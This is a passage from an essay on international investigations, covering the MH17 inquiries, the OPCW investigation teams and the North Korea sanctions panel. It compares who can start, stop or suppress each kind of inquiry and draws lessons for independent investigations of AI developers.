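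### MH17 and the value of several inquiries

On 17 July 2014 a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over a part of eastern Ukraine held by Russian-backed separatists. All 298 people on board died, most of them Dutch. Armed separatists controlled the crash site, fighting kept investigators away for long periods, and Russia denied involvement and published conflicting explanations.

In July 2015 Malaysia and other countries asked the Security Council to create an international criminal tribunal. Eleven members voted in favour, three abstained and Russia vetoed it. But by then several investigations were under way that did not depend on the Council:

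- The Dutch Safety Board looked for the cause without assigning blame. In October 2015 it concluded that a warhead carried by a Russian-made Buk missile had exploded beside the cockpit.
- The open-source group Bellingcat used photographs and videos that people had posted online to follow a Buk launcher through eastern Ukraine, and traced it to Russia's 53rd Anti-Aircraft Missile Brigade.
- Police and prosecutors from the Netherlands, Australia, Belgium, Malaysia and Ukraine formed a joint criminal investigation. They used intercepted phone calls, witnesses and wreckage, and in 2018 they also identified the 53rd Brigade as the source of the launcher.

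Dutch prosecutors then took the case to an ordinary Dutch court. In November 2022 it convicted two Russians and a Ukrainian of murder, all tried in their absence, and acquitted a fourth man. In 2025 the council of the UN's civil aviation agency and the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible for the attack.

The separate inquiries did different jobs as well as backing each other up. The safety board could publish what had hit the aircraft without having to prove who fired it. Bellingcat could publish early, and its work gave the police leads and made it harder for Russia to dismiss the later finding as an invention of governments. The court could then test the evidence against the criminal standard of proof, and it heard from lawyers for the only defendant who chose to be represented, who was also the only one it acquitted.

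The veto still did damage, because a tribunal created by the Council could have obliged every country to hand over suspects. As it is, the three convicted men have served none of their Dutch sentences. Investigators did not identify the missile's crew. In 2023 they suspended the inquiry, saying there were strong indications that President Putin had approved the supply of the missile system but not enough evidence to prosecute. Ukraine's membership of the joint team also let Russia argue that the investigation was biased, since Ukraine was a party to the war and had left the airspace open.

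The downing of flight MH17 left evidence in many places. Wreckage was spread over about 50 square kilometres, and dozens of people had filmed or photographed the launcher. Several inquiries into an AI system, by contrast, might all need the same log from the same company. A single refusal could then defeat all of them, which limits the value of having several investigators.

### Who can start, stop or silence each investigator

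| Investigator | Who can start it | Who can stop it | Who can withhold its report |
|---|---|---|---|
| International inspectors | States, by creating a mandate; the IIT then chooses its own cases | One permanent member, if the Security Council must renew the mandate; a majority of members at the OPCW. A suspect state can refuse entry | The parent organisation; the OPCW publishes IIT reports with some names redacted |
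| Open-source investigators | Anyone | Nobody directly, but governments and companies can cut off images, and donors can stop paying | Only the group itself or its publisher |
| Safety boards | The board, where a law gives it that power | A government that can dismiss members, or a legislature that can cut funds | Usually the board; the government, if the board only advises it |
| Authorities with legal compulsion | Police, prosecutors, regulators, or victims who sue | Senior officials who drop a case, judges who dismiss it, or parties who settle | Investigators, who may keep files secret; judges, who may seal them |
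| Developers and the assessors they admit | The developer | The developer | The developer, unless a contract lets assessors publish; it can often still redact |

The safest arrangements give these three powers to different people. A developer investigating itself holds all three, as does a military investigating its own strike. If outside assessors have a firm right to publish, the developer loses part of the third power, but it can still decline to invite them next time.

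### What makes an inquiry hard to stop

Majority voting is the most direct protection against a veto, and the OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team (IIT) probably wouldn't exist without it. But the losing side doesn't accept the result as its own. The OPCW used to settle most questions by consensus and now votes on many of them. A majority can also be wrong, or can use an investigator against an unpopular country, so the investigators' methods have to be open enough for the losing side to check.

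Sometimes a group of states sets up a new body outside the old institution. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that had monitored sanctions on North Korea for 15 years. Later that year, eleven countries set up a replacement that Russia can't close. But the eleven are the United States and its allies, so North Korea's friends find the new team much easier to ignore than the UN panel, which had included a Russian and a Chinese expert.

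An open-ended mandate would have protected the JIM from the 2017 vetoes of its renewal, because abolishing it would have taken nine votes, and other permanent members could have vetoed the attempt. States dislike such mandates because the same protection makes incompetent or biased investigators very hard to remove. Russia might also have refused to create the JIM without an expiry date. A sensible compromise is a long fixed term, with funding settled at the start and no renewal due just before a major report.

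Keeping copies of the evidence in several countries makes it harder for any one government to suppress a case. The 2018 decision did this by requiring the OPCW to preserve its information and provide it to the IIIM. For AI systems, the copies might include private conversations, military secrets or a model that criminals would like to steal, so states and companies will hand over less if they expect it to be sent abroad. Encrypting the copies would reduce the risk of exposure, but whoever held the keys could block the investigation.

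Publishing findings in stages also helps. By the time Russia ended the JIM, the reports on Khan Shaykhun and the earlier attacks were already public, and no vote could withdraw them. But early publication can reveal to suspects what investigators know, and critics can quote an early mistake for years. It makes sense to publish established facts first, such as which weapon hit a building, and hold back suspects' names until the evidence is stronger.
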